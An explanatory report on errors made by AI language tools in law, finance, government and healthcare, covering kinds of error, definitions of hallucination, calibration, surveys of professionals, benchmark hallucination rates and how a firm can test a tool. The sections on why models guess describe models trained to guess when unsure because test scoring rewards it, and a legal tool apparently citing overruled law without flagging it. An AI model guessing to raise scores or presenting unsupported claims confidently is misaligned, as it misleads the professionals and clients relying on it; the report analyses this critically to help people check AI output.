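# AI errors in law, finance, government and healthcare, and why they are hard to notice

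## What counts as an AI error in professional work

Lawyers, accountants, officials and clinicians now use language models to research questions, summarise records, draft documents and help make decisions. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a computer system that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Its output is often right, but a mistake usually appears in the same polished prose as everything around it, so careful reading alone will often miss it. Some kinds of mistake are harder to find than others, and the kinds are easier to understand with some knowledge of how these systems produce an answer.

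### From question to answer

Developers build a model in stages. During pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. When it predicts wrongly, an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections inside it. Post-training then refines the model, partly by rewarding the kinds of output that people prefer. The finished model is a huge set of numbers. It stores patterns from its training documents rather than copies it can consult, and these patterns are strong for famous facts and weak for obscure ones.

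When someone types a question, the model calculates how likely each possible next word (or piece of a word) is. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), a study of AI legal research tools, uses the example of asking what year a court decided a case. The training text repeats the date of *Brown v. Board of Education* many times. It may not contain the date of an obscure case at all, but the model still produces a year that looks just as realistic. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), written for judges in England and Wales, describes chatbot output as "the most likely combination of words", which is "not necessarily the most accurate answer". Training also tends to reward models more for guessing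 than for leaving a question unanswered.

Many current models write out intermediate steps before giving a final answer. This helps a lot with mathematics and code, but the steps come from the same kind of prediction as the answer and can also be wrong.

In retrieval, a search system picks out documents that seem relevant and adds their text to the prompt alongside the question before the model writes its answer. Magesh and colleagues compare this to working open-book rather than closed-book. It helps most with recent and obscure facts. But most retrieval systems choose documents by how closely the text resembles the question, so they can return a passage from the wrong state or the wrong decade. The model also still writes its answer word by word, and it may follow a pattern from training even when the retrieved text contradicts it.

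An agent is a model that works through a task over many steps, using tools such as web search or file editing. An agent asked for a quarterly expense report might open a folder of spreadsheets, copy figures across, write formulas and email the result to a manager. Each step uses what the earlier steps produced, so errors can build up. The user may see only the finished report, whereas a chatbot's user reads every reply. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats agents as a heightened risk because people have fewer chances to step in.

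### Five kinds of error

The examples in this table are invented.

| Error | Example | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication: the model invents the thing itself | A brief cites *Harlow v. Denby Freight* (2019). No court ever decided such a case. | Looking up the source |
| Misrepresentation: a false account of a real source | A summary gives a lease's notice period as three months. Clause 14 sets six. | Opening the source and reading clause 14 |
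| Omission: a material fact is missing | A summary of a patient's records leaves out the penicillin allergy on page 212. | Reading the records again |
| Outdated information: once true, now false | A letter gives a filing fee of £150. The agency raised it to £180 in April. | Looking up the current fee |
| Wrong calculation | A report adds invoices of £18,400, £7,250 and £3,900 and gives £28,550. | Redoing the sum, which comes to £29,550 |

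Only the last of these is visible in the output alone, because the report prints its invoices. If it printed just the total, a checker would have to go back to the ledger. Occasionally something else on the page reveals an error, such as two sentences that contradict each other or a rule that an experienced reader knows to be wrong. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary lists some signs that a submission came from a chatbot, including unfamiliar citations and American spelling. These signs are reasons to check more closely, but a submission can lack them and still contain AI errors.

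Fabrication is the error that makes the news, and it is the easiest to catch if the checker reads what the search returns. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, classified the citation errors they found in American court filings. In one, an attorney cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* with a database number that belongs to a different case, *Dolberry v. Jakob*. Someone who typed in the number and saw that a case came up might have marked the citation as correct.

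Misrepresentation takes more work to detect, because the source exists and has to be read. Liu and colleagues split it into wrong page references, altered quotations, and real cases cited for something they do not support. Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases because they are subtler. In one answer, the 2024 version of Lexis+ AI, a legal research tool, presented a Missouri ban on sleeping on state-owned land as current law and cited *Byrd v. State*. The link worked and the case was on the right subject, but the Missouri Supreme Court had struck down that law in *Byrd*.

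Reading the cited source may not reveal that information is outdated. Another Lexis+ AI answer applied the "undue burden" test for abortion restrictions and linked to a real case that described the test accurately and that no court had overturned. But the test came from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court overruled in 2022. A lawyer who read the linked case would have found support for the answer, and would have needed to check separately whether the test was still law.

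Omissions take the most work to find. Every sentence in the patient summary could be true, and a checker who traced each one to the records would pass the document even if it left out something important. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) treats hallucination as inherent to these systems and presents software that focuses on bringing missing facts and unsupported claims to a human checker's attention. Without such help, the checker must read the original, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary. An output's verification cost is the time and skill needed to check it well enough to rely on it. For omissions, this can approach the time and skill needed to do the work from scratch.

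### Two meanings of "hallucination"

Most studies of AI error count "hallucinations", but they do not all count the same thing. A statement can be false about the world or unfaithful to a document the model was supposed to follow. Statements have one of these faults without the other more often than one might expect.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a test of language models, calls a hallucination "extrinsic" if it is inconsistent with the training data and "intrinsic" if it conflicts with the supplied text or lacks support there. Whether an answer is a hallucination therefore does not depend on whether it is true. In one example, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 is asked in late 2024 about the most recent Summer Olympics and answers Tokyo, 2021. The answer is wrong because Paris had hosted the Games that summer, but it is not a hallucination because it agrees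 with the training data. In another example, the model is given a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars and is asked where, according to the document, they took place. The answer "Paris" is a hallucination, even though Paris did host the Games, because it conflicts with the document.

Other sources define hallucination differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes outdated information, which Bang and colleagues expressly reject. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) would reserve the word for confident errors, so a wrong answer with a suitable warning would not qualify. Magesh and colleagues count an answer as hallucinated if it contains a factual error or cites a source that does not support it. Under that definition, "the Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage" is a hallucination if it cites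 *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning.

Vendors have used their own definitions of "hallucination". According to Magesh and colleagues, one Thomson Reuters executive seemed to use the word only for invented cases and statutes, while another used it for plausible answers that are completely false. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, which was defensible only in the sense that the links led to real documents.

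The choice of definition can change a reported error rate several times over. Suppose a legal research tool gives 100 answers. Two cite cases that do not exist. Ten cite real cases, supplied by the tool's own search, for claims those cases do not support. Five state a repealed rule that is still in both the training data and the retrieved documents. The hallucination rate is 2% if only invented cases count, 12% under the *HalluLens* definition, and 17% under the *Hallucination-Free?* definition. If six of the remaining answers covered only half of the question, none of these figures would change, because even *Hallucination-Free?* scored a partly responsive answer as correct if what it contained was accurate.

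Which meaning matters to someone relying on the output depends on the task. A contract summary should match the contract, even where the contract is foolish or mistaken. An answer about the law should be true, whatever the retrieved documents contain. A definition covering both cases would be a statement presented as fact that is false or unsupported by the source it was meant to follow. This includes fabrications, misrepresentations, wrong sums and outdated rules presented as current. It excludes omissions, which are not statements, so a low hallucination rate is not evidence that a tool's summaries are complete.

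### Calibration, and what fluent wording is worth

If the output marked its doubtful parts, nobody would need to check everything. Calibration is the match between how confident a model or person sounds and how often they are right. If a perfectly calibrated adviser gives 100 answers at 80% confidence, about 80 of them are correct.

A common measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into groups by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

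ECE = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |average confidence − accuracy|

Suppose a tool gives 60 answers at 90% confidence and gets 45 (75%) right. It gives another 40 at 50% confidence and gets 20 (50%) right. Its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy weighted by the share of answers in each group, is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

A model can be perfectly calibrated and still give no help in finding its errors. Yona and colleagues describe one that attaches 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time. To help identify the wrong answers, a model must have higher confidence in its right answers than in its wrong ones, a property they call discrimination. In their simulation of a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate, reducing errors to 5% by withholding low-confidence answers meant also withholding 52% of the correct ones.

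Chatbot users rarely see even this imperfect signal, which lies in the probabilities the model calculates for its words. Much of it is lost when the model writes its answer. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compared four signals on multiple-choice questions in seven languages. The internal probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement between repeated answers to the same question, then hedging phrases such as "probably". The percentage a model gives when asked how sure it is, which a busy professional might be most tempted to use, was the worst calibrated.

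Without a usable signal, readers judge an answer by how it reads. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people answers with the models' usual explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. They scored the ratings by how often a right answer got a higher rating than a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. Readers scored about 0.59 to 0.60, while the models' internal probabilities, which the readers could not see, scored 0.75 to 0.78. Most participants had no expertise in the subjects and the models are old (GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o), so a specialist reading today's output may do better.

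The underlying difficulty does not depend on the version, though. A model produces false sentences by the same process as true ones, and with the same professional vocabulary. A colleague who put effort into polishing a memo may also have taken care with the facts. A model can produce polished prose without that effort, so the polish is almost no evidence of accuracy.

### One query, from question to filing

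Suppose a lawyer represents a shop with a leaking roof. She asks a legal research tool which statute lets a commercial tenant withhold rent until the landlord makes repairs.

The lawyer's question is risky because it assumes that such a statute exists and doesn't name the state. Models tend to answer as if the premise of a question were true. A tool asked about a dissent that Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg never wrote may simply explain it. Magesh and colleagues found that a Thomson Reuters tool did not correct a user's mistake about Ginsburg's position on same-sex marriage and added more false details. The lawyer can remove this risk by naming the state and asking whether a tenant there may withhold rent.

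Next the tool searches. It may return cases about flats instead of shops, or cases from a neighbouring state. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, the answer offered a real case, probably because the plaintiff's name was William Luther. An attentive reader could have caught that one on the screen, since the answer went on to attribute the decision to a Judge Ellis. (That was wrong too. Judge Brinkema wrote it.)

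Even with the right case in the prompt, the model may state the opposite of what the court decided, or present the losing side's argument as the ruling. Westlaw's 2024 tool did both. The model may also leave out a citation where it matters most. Magesh and colleagues suspected that Westlaw's tool suppressed links to overruled cases while keeping statements that came from them. Uncited sentences therefore need as much checking as cited ones.

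The lawyer now drafts her brief, perhaps using a chatbot to tighten the prose, which can change a word or two in a quotation. Before she files, she can check that each case exists under the name and number given, that the page is right, that the quotation matches word for word, that the case supports the point, and that it is still good law. The brief could pass all of these checks and still omit the leading case against her client, because the tool never mentioned it. She has to run her own search to find that case. Liu and colleagues note that lawyers who have had to explain fabricated citations to a court have often pleaded lack of time.

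The lawyer who signs a filing remains responsible for checking it. Any errors she misses go to opposing counsel, law clerks and the judge. Liu and colleagues identified more than 1,000 filings with fabricated citations, and the courts they quote consider themselves badly placed to do this checking. In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary tells judges they may need to ask lawyers to confirm that they have independently verified any research or citations from a chatbot.

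## What professionals report about AI errors

Surveys and interviews capture only the errors that people caught or heard about later, so they cannot give an error rate. They do indicate roughly how many people run into errors and how much time checking takes. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude chatbot, published the largest such source, *What 81,000 people want from AI*, in March 2026.

### 80,508 interviews in one week

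In December 2025 Anthropic invited people with personal Claude accounts to talk to Anthropic Interviewer, a version of Claude instructed to run interviews. In one week, 80,508 people in 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. The interviewer asked everyone what they most wanted from AI, whether AI had ever taken a step towards that, and whether AI could develop in ways that went against their values. It adapted its follow-up questions to their answers. Classifiers built on Claude then sorted the transcripts into categories.

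Unreliability was the most common worry, raised by 26.7% of people, against 22.3% for jobs and the economy and 21.9% for the loss of human autonomy. The category covers hallucinations, fake citations and other inaccuracies, as well as checking so laborious that it defeats the purpose of using AI. People raised 2.3 worries on average, so the 26.7% includes many who had other worries too. PYMNTS's *AI Hallucinations Worry Users More Than Threat of Job Loss, Anthropic Says* reported that just under 27% were "most concerned" about AI's mistakes, which the study doesn't support. The study also found that worry about jobs was the strongest predictor of how people felt about AI overall.

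Anthropic also searched each full interview for certain benefits and harms, and noted whether people spoke from experience. This produced higher figures for unreliability.

| What people described | All interviewees | Had seen it first-hand | Expected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI helps with decisions | 22% | 19% | 3% |
| Unreliable AI impedes good decisions | 37% | 29% | 8% |
| AI saves time | 50% | 37% | 13% |
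| The time saved is illusory | 18% | 17% | 1% |

Of the people who described unreliability that impedes decisions, 79% had experienced it themselves or watched it happen, not just read about it in the news. Anthropic paired five benefits with five harms, and decision-making was the only pair in which more people raised the harm than the benefit.

People in law, finance, government and healthcare raised the tension between AI's help with decisions and its unreliability at nearly twice the average rate. Nearly half of the lawyers had experienced unreliability themselves, yet lawyers also reported the highest rates of actual benefit to their decisions. Heavy use could explain both, because people who ask a chatbot more questions have more chances to get useful answers and false ones. In all five pairs of benefits and harms, people who described the benefit were also more likely to describe the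 harm. Lawyers are also used to looking things up, so they may catch errors that other people miss. The high rate among lawyers is therefore weak evidence that models get law wrong more often than other subjects.

People who gave up on AI after a bad mistake are mostly missing from the sample, which would make errors look rarer than they are. Keen users are probably overrepresented, and they have more opportunities to encounter errors, which would make errors look more common. A nurse whose only AI tool is the one her hospital provides could not take part. Participants did not have to say whether they had encountered an error, so not mentioning one is weak evidence that they hadn't. Someone misled once in two years also counts the same as someone misled every week. The classifiers could also misclassify an answer or a passing mention of someone's job.

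People may not describe their own habits accurately. In a pilot with 1,250 professionals, Anthropic (2025) found that 65% described AI's main role as working with them on tasks, and 35% as doing tasks for them. In records of actual Claude conversations, the shares were 47% and 49%. The two groups of users were different, and people may rework an answer after they close the chat, so either could explain the gap. But people may also overestimate their own part in the work, and if they do, they might also overestimate how carefully they check it.

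Anthropic was also studying its own customers, and it used its own product to interview them and categorize their answers. It wrote the questions and chose which quotations to publish. The reliability findings are unflattering to the company, which is some reason to take them seriously. However, they describe the models people had used by the end of 2025, which are well behind those of late 2026. The percentages are best read as a record of what a very large group of willing users had encountered by then.

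### A "large, slow hallucination"

In the study, a researcher in the United States described getting caught in "a large, slow hallucination", with "answers that were internally consistent, confident, and wrong in subtle but compounding ways".

The answers were consistent with one another and contained no hedging, so two possible warning signs were missing. Because the errors built on one another, correcting only the latest answer would not have fixed the researcher's work.

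In an invented example, an analyst asks a model to compare a company's results over several years, and the model treats the financial year as ending in December when it ends in June. This puts half of each year's sales in the wrong period. The model then attributes a fall in sales to an event that happened after the fall, and recommends a budget based on that explanation. The analyst asks whether the budget fits the earlier findings, and it does, because they all rest on the same wrong date. To find the mistake, the analyst would have to check the company's accounts.

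The researcher recognised the hallucination only in hindsight. The quotation does not include how long it lasted, what consequences it had or how the researcher eventually noticed it, and one recollection cannot establish how often such errors happen. However, researchers have since measured the same pattern in documents that models edit over many steps.

### Time lost to checking

Interviewees often complained more about the work of looking for errors than about the errors themselves. One American told Anthropic's interviewer that a confident but often wrong assistant creates a permanent "fact-check tax". A Brazilian employee had to take photographs to get a model to accept a correction. In the earlier pilot, a mathematician said that checking the output took about as long as doing the work without AI. An information security researcher thought having to confirm every detail "kind of defeats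 the purpose" of using an agent. Trust and reliability were the main barrier to using AI in 79% of the pilot's 125 interviews with scientists.

However, 86% of the general sample of professionals in the pilot said AI saves them time. In the later study, twice as many people had experienced time savings as had experienced illusory ones. The illusory category also includes people who got busier because their employers or clients expected more, and it is unclear how much of the category is due to checking AI output.

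Lawyers and scientists seem to gain less productivity from AI than most workers. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) used Claude to rate the productivity gains people described in the same interviews, on a scale from 1 (less productive) to 7. The average was 5.1, which corresponds to "substantially more productive", and legal and scientific workers had the smallest gains of any occupational group. One lawyer had given a model very specific rules for reading legal documents and complained that "it diverges every time". The need to check AI output is an obvious possible explanation for the smaller gains, but the analysis did not test it. In addition, 42% of all respondents gave no clear indication of their productivity.

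Workday's *Beyond Productivity* found that rework offsets roughly 37% of the time AI saves. The software company surveyed 3,200 people in November 2025, all at organisations with at least $100 million in annual revenue. At that rate, someone who saves five hours a week with AI loses about one hour and 50 minutes to rework, leaving a net saving of more than three hours.

Workday calculated the 37% by asking people how much time they saved by using AI themselves, then how long they spent fixing poor AI output *received from others*. The figure therefore leaves out the time people spend checking their own AI output before passing it on, which is what the mathematician was complaining about. The report also describes another figure inconsistently. In one place it says that 77% of a group of enthusiastic users check AI output with more rigour than human work, and in another that 77% check it with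 "the same or more rigor". Someone who checks both with equal rigour would count only under the second wording.

The other survey concerns "workslop", poor AI-generated work that people send to their colleagues. BetterUp, a coaching company, surveyed 1,150 US desk workers in September 2025 with the Stanford Social Media Lab, and 40% had received workslop in the past month. Respondents estimated that it made up 15.4% of the work content they received, according to The Decoder. Each instance took nearly two hours to deal with, but AB magazine reports that this was only about 20 minutes more than if the sender had not used AI. Workslop also covers more than errors, since a document can count as workslop for being too long or hard to read even if all its facts are right.

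### Unchecked answers and mistakes

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, a report for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. Among employees who use AI, 66% said they had relied on its output at work without evaluating it, and 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI.

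Both figures include people who answered "rarely". Without them, 42% relied on unevaluated output at least sometimes, and 31% made mistakes at least sometimes. These figures are still large, and they may be too low, because people tend to play down behaviour that makes them look careless, even in an anonymous survey like this one. But relying on an unchecked answer is sensible when little depends on it, and the question did not distinguish between tasks such as writing a lunch invitation and writing a legal opinion. Some of the mistakes could also have come from people misreading correct answers.

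The survey ran from November 2024 to January 2025, as Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025) records, so it is older than the Anthropic interviews. KPMG helped to fund it, but the university team ran it independently. (KPMG later withdrew a different report on AI. The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report* describes how UBS, the NHS and others objected that its claims about them were made up.)

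Gillespie and colleagues found no differences between industries in complacent or inappropriate use of AI after controlling for how often people used it. This is consistent with Anthropic's finding that four professions talk about unreliability far more than average. Staff in a hospital and a shop may be equally careless, but the hospital's staff have more reason to remember a wrong answer. AI use varied a lot between sectors. Finance and insurance was among the sectors where employees used AI most, while government and healthcare were among the lowest, at 43–47%. People who use AI less have fewer chances to encounter errors, so a lack of complaints from government and healthcare would not mean that their tools were better.

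Employees with AI training were more likely than those without it to evaluate AI output regularly (53% against 40%), but also more likely to report complacent or inappropriate use (63% against 46%), even after the same adjustment for frequency. Employees who trusted AI more scrutinized its output less. A survey cannot establish cause and effect, and experiments on how people respond to wrong answers are better suited to that.

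Legal Cheek's *Lawyers are using AI despite lacking trust in it, research finds* (2026) describes a survey of more than 250 legal professionals by the recruitment firm Paragon Legal. In the survey, 67% said they had needed to override or correct AI output, and 58% said they would not feel comfortable submitting an AI-drafted document to a court or regulator. Legal Futures' *Growing number of lawyers worried about AI errors* reports that the share of lawyers worried about inaccurate or fabricated output rose from 57% at the start of 2024 to 83% in the latest LexisNexis survey, even as the share using AI for legal work reached 94%.

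The rise is a little surprising because the models improved over that period. Court cases about invented citations may have frightened people, or lawyers may now use AI for work where an error would do more harm. LexisNexis also has a commercial interest in the results. *Scaling up*, its report on the mid-2026 survey of 543 UK legal professionals, stresses their preference for AI grounded in trustworthy legal sources, which is the kind of product the company offers.

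The Journal of Accountancy reports that 86% of chief financial officers surveyed by the vendor Maximor said their team had encountered inaccurate or hallucinated data while using AI. An officer with a team of twenty could answer yes if one person had seen one wrong figure, so this result is compatible with a low error rate.

Errors that get past a company's own checks are more worrying. In a survey of more than 2,000 finance, legal, risk and sustainability professionals, 26% of executives said internal audits had found AI errors that had already reached investors, other outside audiences or the board, according to FM magazine's *AI errors and poor data quality fuel investor scrutiny*. In the same survey, 84% of executives trusted AI to be accurate, according to Accounting Today's *84% of execs trust AI is accurate*. If both percentages cover the same executives, at least one in ten trusted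 AI to be accurate and knew of such errors.

In a survey by Dext, 31% of accountants said they saw AI-related errors every week, and only 5% said they had never seen one. Dext sells accounting software and argues for specialist tools over general chatbots. TechRound reports that the errors often look reasonable at first glance. The accountants said businesses often realise something is wrong only when they get a letter from HMRC, the UK tax authority, or a payment doesn't match what they expected.

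## Estimating how often a tool will be wrong

Before a firm adopts an AI tool, it needs to know how likely the tool is to give a wrong answer. Surveys of users cannot provide this figure. Research into why models guess gives some idea of which answers to distrust, and public tests allow rough comparisons between models, but the firm has to test the tool on its own work to measure the error rate.

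### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

The paper, by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, traces such answers to both stages of training. In pre-training, a model learns patterns, such as those in spelling. Birthdays follow no pattern, because nothing else about a person reveals the date. If the training text never gave Kalai's birthday, the model has no basis for choosing the true date over the 364 false ones.

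To make this precise, Kalai and colleagues compare writing statements with the easier job of sorting them into true and false. They imagine a pile that is half true statements and half random errors. The model sorts the pile by treating a statement as true if it gives that statement a high enough probability. They then prove that, roughly,

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting

The exact version subtracts two terms, which are small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones and the model's probabilities match its training text. For birthdays it has never seen, the model can tell right dates from wrong ones no better than a coin toss, which is wrong half the time. Nearly every such birthday it writes will therefore be wrong.

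The paper estimates how many facts are like this using a method from Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher logs 100 sightings and 20 of them are of species she saw only once, the chance that her next sighting will be of a species new to her is about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from pre-training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, so the real rate could be higher.

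In professional work, the riskiest facts should therefore be those that few documents state, such as the filing fee at a small tribunal or the year-end of a private company. But rarity does not explain every error. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in all ten trials, while DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, got it right by spelling the word out. A model may also learn a mistake that many documents repeat.

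Post-training could teach a model to admit that it does not know. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this, because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 points on average, so a model that always guesses gets a higher score than an otherwise identical model that admits when it does not know.

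A penalty for wrong answers changes the best strategy. If p is the chance that a guess is right, its average score is

p − (1 − p) × penalty

| Chance the guess is right | No penalty | Lose 1 point | Lose 3 points | Lose 9 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

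"I don't know" scores zero in every column, so a model should guess only where the number is positive. The paper proposes telling models to answer only above a stated level of confidence, t, and setting the penalty at t/(1 − t), which makes guessing pay only above that level. Penalties of 1, 3 and 9 correspond to confidence levels of 50%, 75% and 90%. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for 75%, but its formula gives 3.)

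Of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit. At least one prominent ranking now rewards not guessing a little. The testing company Artificial Analysis gives it 5% of the weight in its overall index, and gives 10% to accuracy on the same questions, according to *Intelligence Benchmarking*. It is unclear how much of the guessing in current models comes from test scoring. Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing raises expected scores under the usual rules, but they do not measure how strongly developers respond to those rules.

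### Whether hallucination is unavoidable

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved an earlier version of the birthday result. It applies to base models, which have only been through pre-training. The model in the proof produces statements without being asked a question, and the proof doesn't account for the response "I don't know".

*Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, explains that the proof also counts any statement absent from the source of the training text as a hallucination. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate if it stated a true fact that Wikipedia lacks.

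Kalai and colleagues also describe work by Kalavasis and colleagues, and separately by Kleinberg and Mullainathan, which found that for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training text must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. Some questions, such as what an encrypted message contains, are also too hard for any ordinary computer to answer in a reasonable time.

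Even so, Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. Their counterexample is a system that uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, although few people would pay for it. The proofs don't rule out such a system because they apply only to systems that are calibrated, in the sense that their output matches the frequencies in ordinary text, and a professional has no reason to need that match.

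Abstention replaces some wrong answers with gaps, which are much easier to deal with because the user can see them and look elsewhere. But the model also withholds answers it would have got right, and in the simulation by Yona and colleagues it withheld more than half of them. Abstention does little about errors the model makes with high confidence, such as stating a repealed rule that still appears on thousands of web pages. It does nothing about omissions, such as an allergy left out of a summary, because there is no question for the model to decline. Someone choosing a tool should therefore expect any useful one to make some errors, and should find out how often it declines to answer as well as how often it is wrong.

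### What a published hallucination rate means

One widely cited measure comes from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge in areas that include law, health and business. It defines the rate as

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate is the share of questions the model answered wrongly, out of all those it did not answer correctly. It measures the model's tendency to guess. Because it excludes right answers, a model with a 50% rate may be wrong far less than half the time.

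In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. A few weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

To turn such a rate into a chance of error, one also needs the model's accuracy on the same test. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of questions correctly. Out of 100 questions, that leaves 42, and 11% of 42 is about 5 wrong answers. The other 37 are partial answers or questions it declined. Of the 63 full answers, right or wrong, about 7% are wrong. With a for accuracy and h for the hallucination rate,

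chance that a question gets a wrong answer = h × (1 − a)

chance that a full answer is wrong = h × (1 − a) ÷ [a + h × (1 − a)]

| Model | Hallucination rate | Right, per 100 questions | Wrong, per 100 questions | Partial or declined, per 100 questions | Share of full answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | 65–79 | 12–21 | 9–14 | 14–24% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | about 57% | 79 | 12 | 9 | 13% |
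| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | about 65 | 17 | 17 | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58 | 5 | 37 | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |

The table's accuracy for Claude Opus 5.5 and hallucination rate for Claude Fable 5.2 were calculated from the net scores that Artificial Analysis publishes, which are right answers minus wrong ones per 100 questions. GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy, after Claude Fable 5.2, so its accuracy was between 65% and 79%.

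Claude Fable 5.2 had the best net score, 67, even though it guessed on more than half of the questions it could not answer correctly. It answered so many questions correctly that it had few occasions to guess. But a net score gives a wrong answer the same weight as a right one. If a wrong answer counts three times as much, Claude Fable 5.2 and the two Gemini models finish within about two points of one another. If it counts nine times as much, Gemini 4 Argon scores about 29 and Claude Fable 5.2 about −29. The best model on this test therefore depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

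These percentages don't measure the chance that a tool will get a client's question wrong. The models answer the test's 3,000 questions without web search or any other tool. When Artificial Analysis (2026) updated the test in October, it removed questions that had become too easy, and most models' scores fell as a result. A tool that searches the firm's own documents might do much better, or might make different mistakes, such as misreading what it finds.

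Developers also publish their own rates. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% in its launch post for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, then changed it to 2% a few hours later. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that its numbers were the best estimate of the model's performance. On the Artificial Analysis test, the same model's rate was 50%. Different questions and definitions can produce gaps this wide, so a rate is of little use to a buyer unless the developer describes what it counted.

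### Testing a tool on one's own work

Suppose a pension administrator wants a tool to draft replies to members' questions from the scheme's rules. The administrator could test it on a random sample of 300 of last year's enquiries. Someone who knows the rules would write down the correct answer to each before seeing the tool's reply, because a polished draft can sway the person marking it. The tool should run with the same documents, instructions and settings that staff will use. The administrator could also add some questions the rules don't cover, and score them separately, to check whether its replies make that clear.

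The test cases should be ones that were not in the model's training data. Public test questions, often with their answers, spread across the internet and into training data. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) reworded 100 questions from a well-known public test to describe key names indirectly. Across six older models, accuracy on the law questions fell from 63.5% to 43.7%. The size of the effect of prior exposure is doubtful, however, because there were only about 17 law questions, the new wording may have made some of them harder, and the paper gives two conflicting figures for the average drop across all subjects (7 points and 11.5). On its own test, Artificial Analysis found almost no difference between public and private questions. A firm can avoid the problem altogether by testing the model on its own unpublished files.

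Errors need sorting by severity, because a single total would treat a wrong pension amount like an old phone number. The administrator might use these categories:

- **Critical:** the member could lose money or miss a deadline, for example because the reply gives the wrong retirement date.
- **Material:** the reply needs correcting before it goes out, but the main answer is right. It might cite the wrong rule.
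- **Minor:** the slip would not affect what the member does.

Omissions belong in these categories too. Leaving out a transfer deadline, for example, is a critical error. Some public tests now take a similar approach. In the version of the Harvey company's legal test that Artificial Analysis runs, work that meets every other criterion gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination.

A tool that makes no errors in a test may still make them in use. If its true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with an error-free test, which is about 3 ÷ n. After 60 cases without an error, the true rate could be as high as about 5%, and after 300, about 1%.

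The same reasoning also works when the test finds errors. The table gives the upper limit on the true error rate at 95% confidence. If the true rate were any higher, a test would find this few errors less than 5% of the time.

| Errors found | Upper limit after 60 cases | Upper limit after 300 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 12.4% | 2.6% |

The administrator can apply this to each category. If 12 of 300 replies contain minor errors and none contain critical ones, the best estimate of the minor error rate is 4%, and the critical error rate is probably below 1%. If the tool drafts 5,000 replies a year, a rate just under 1% would still mean nearly 50 critical errors. Showing that the rate is probably below 0.1% would take about 3,000 cases with no critical errors, more than most firms could prepare.

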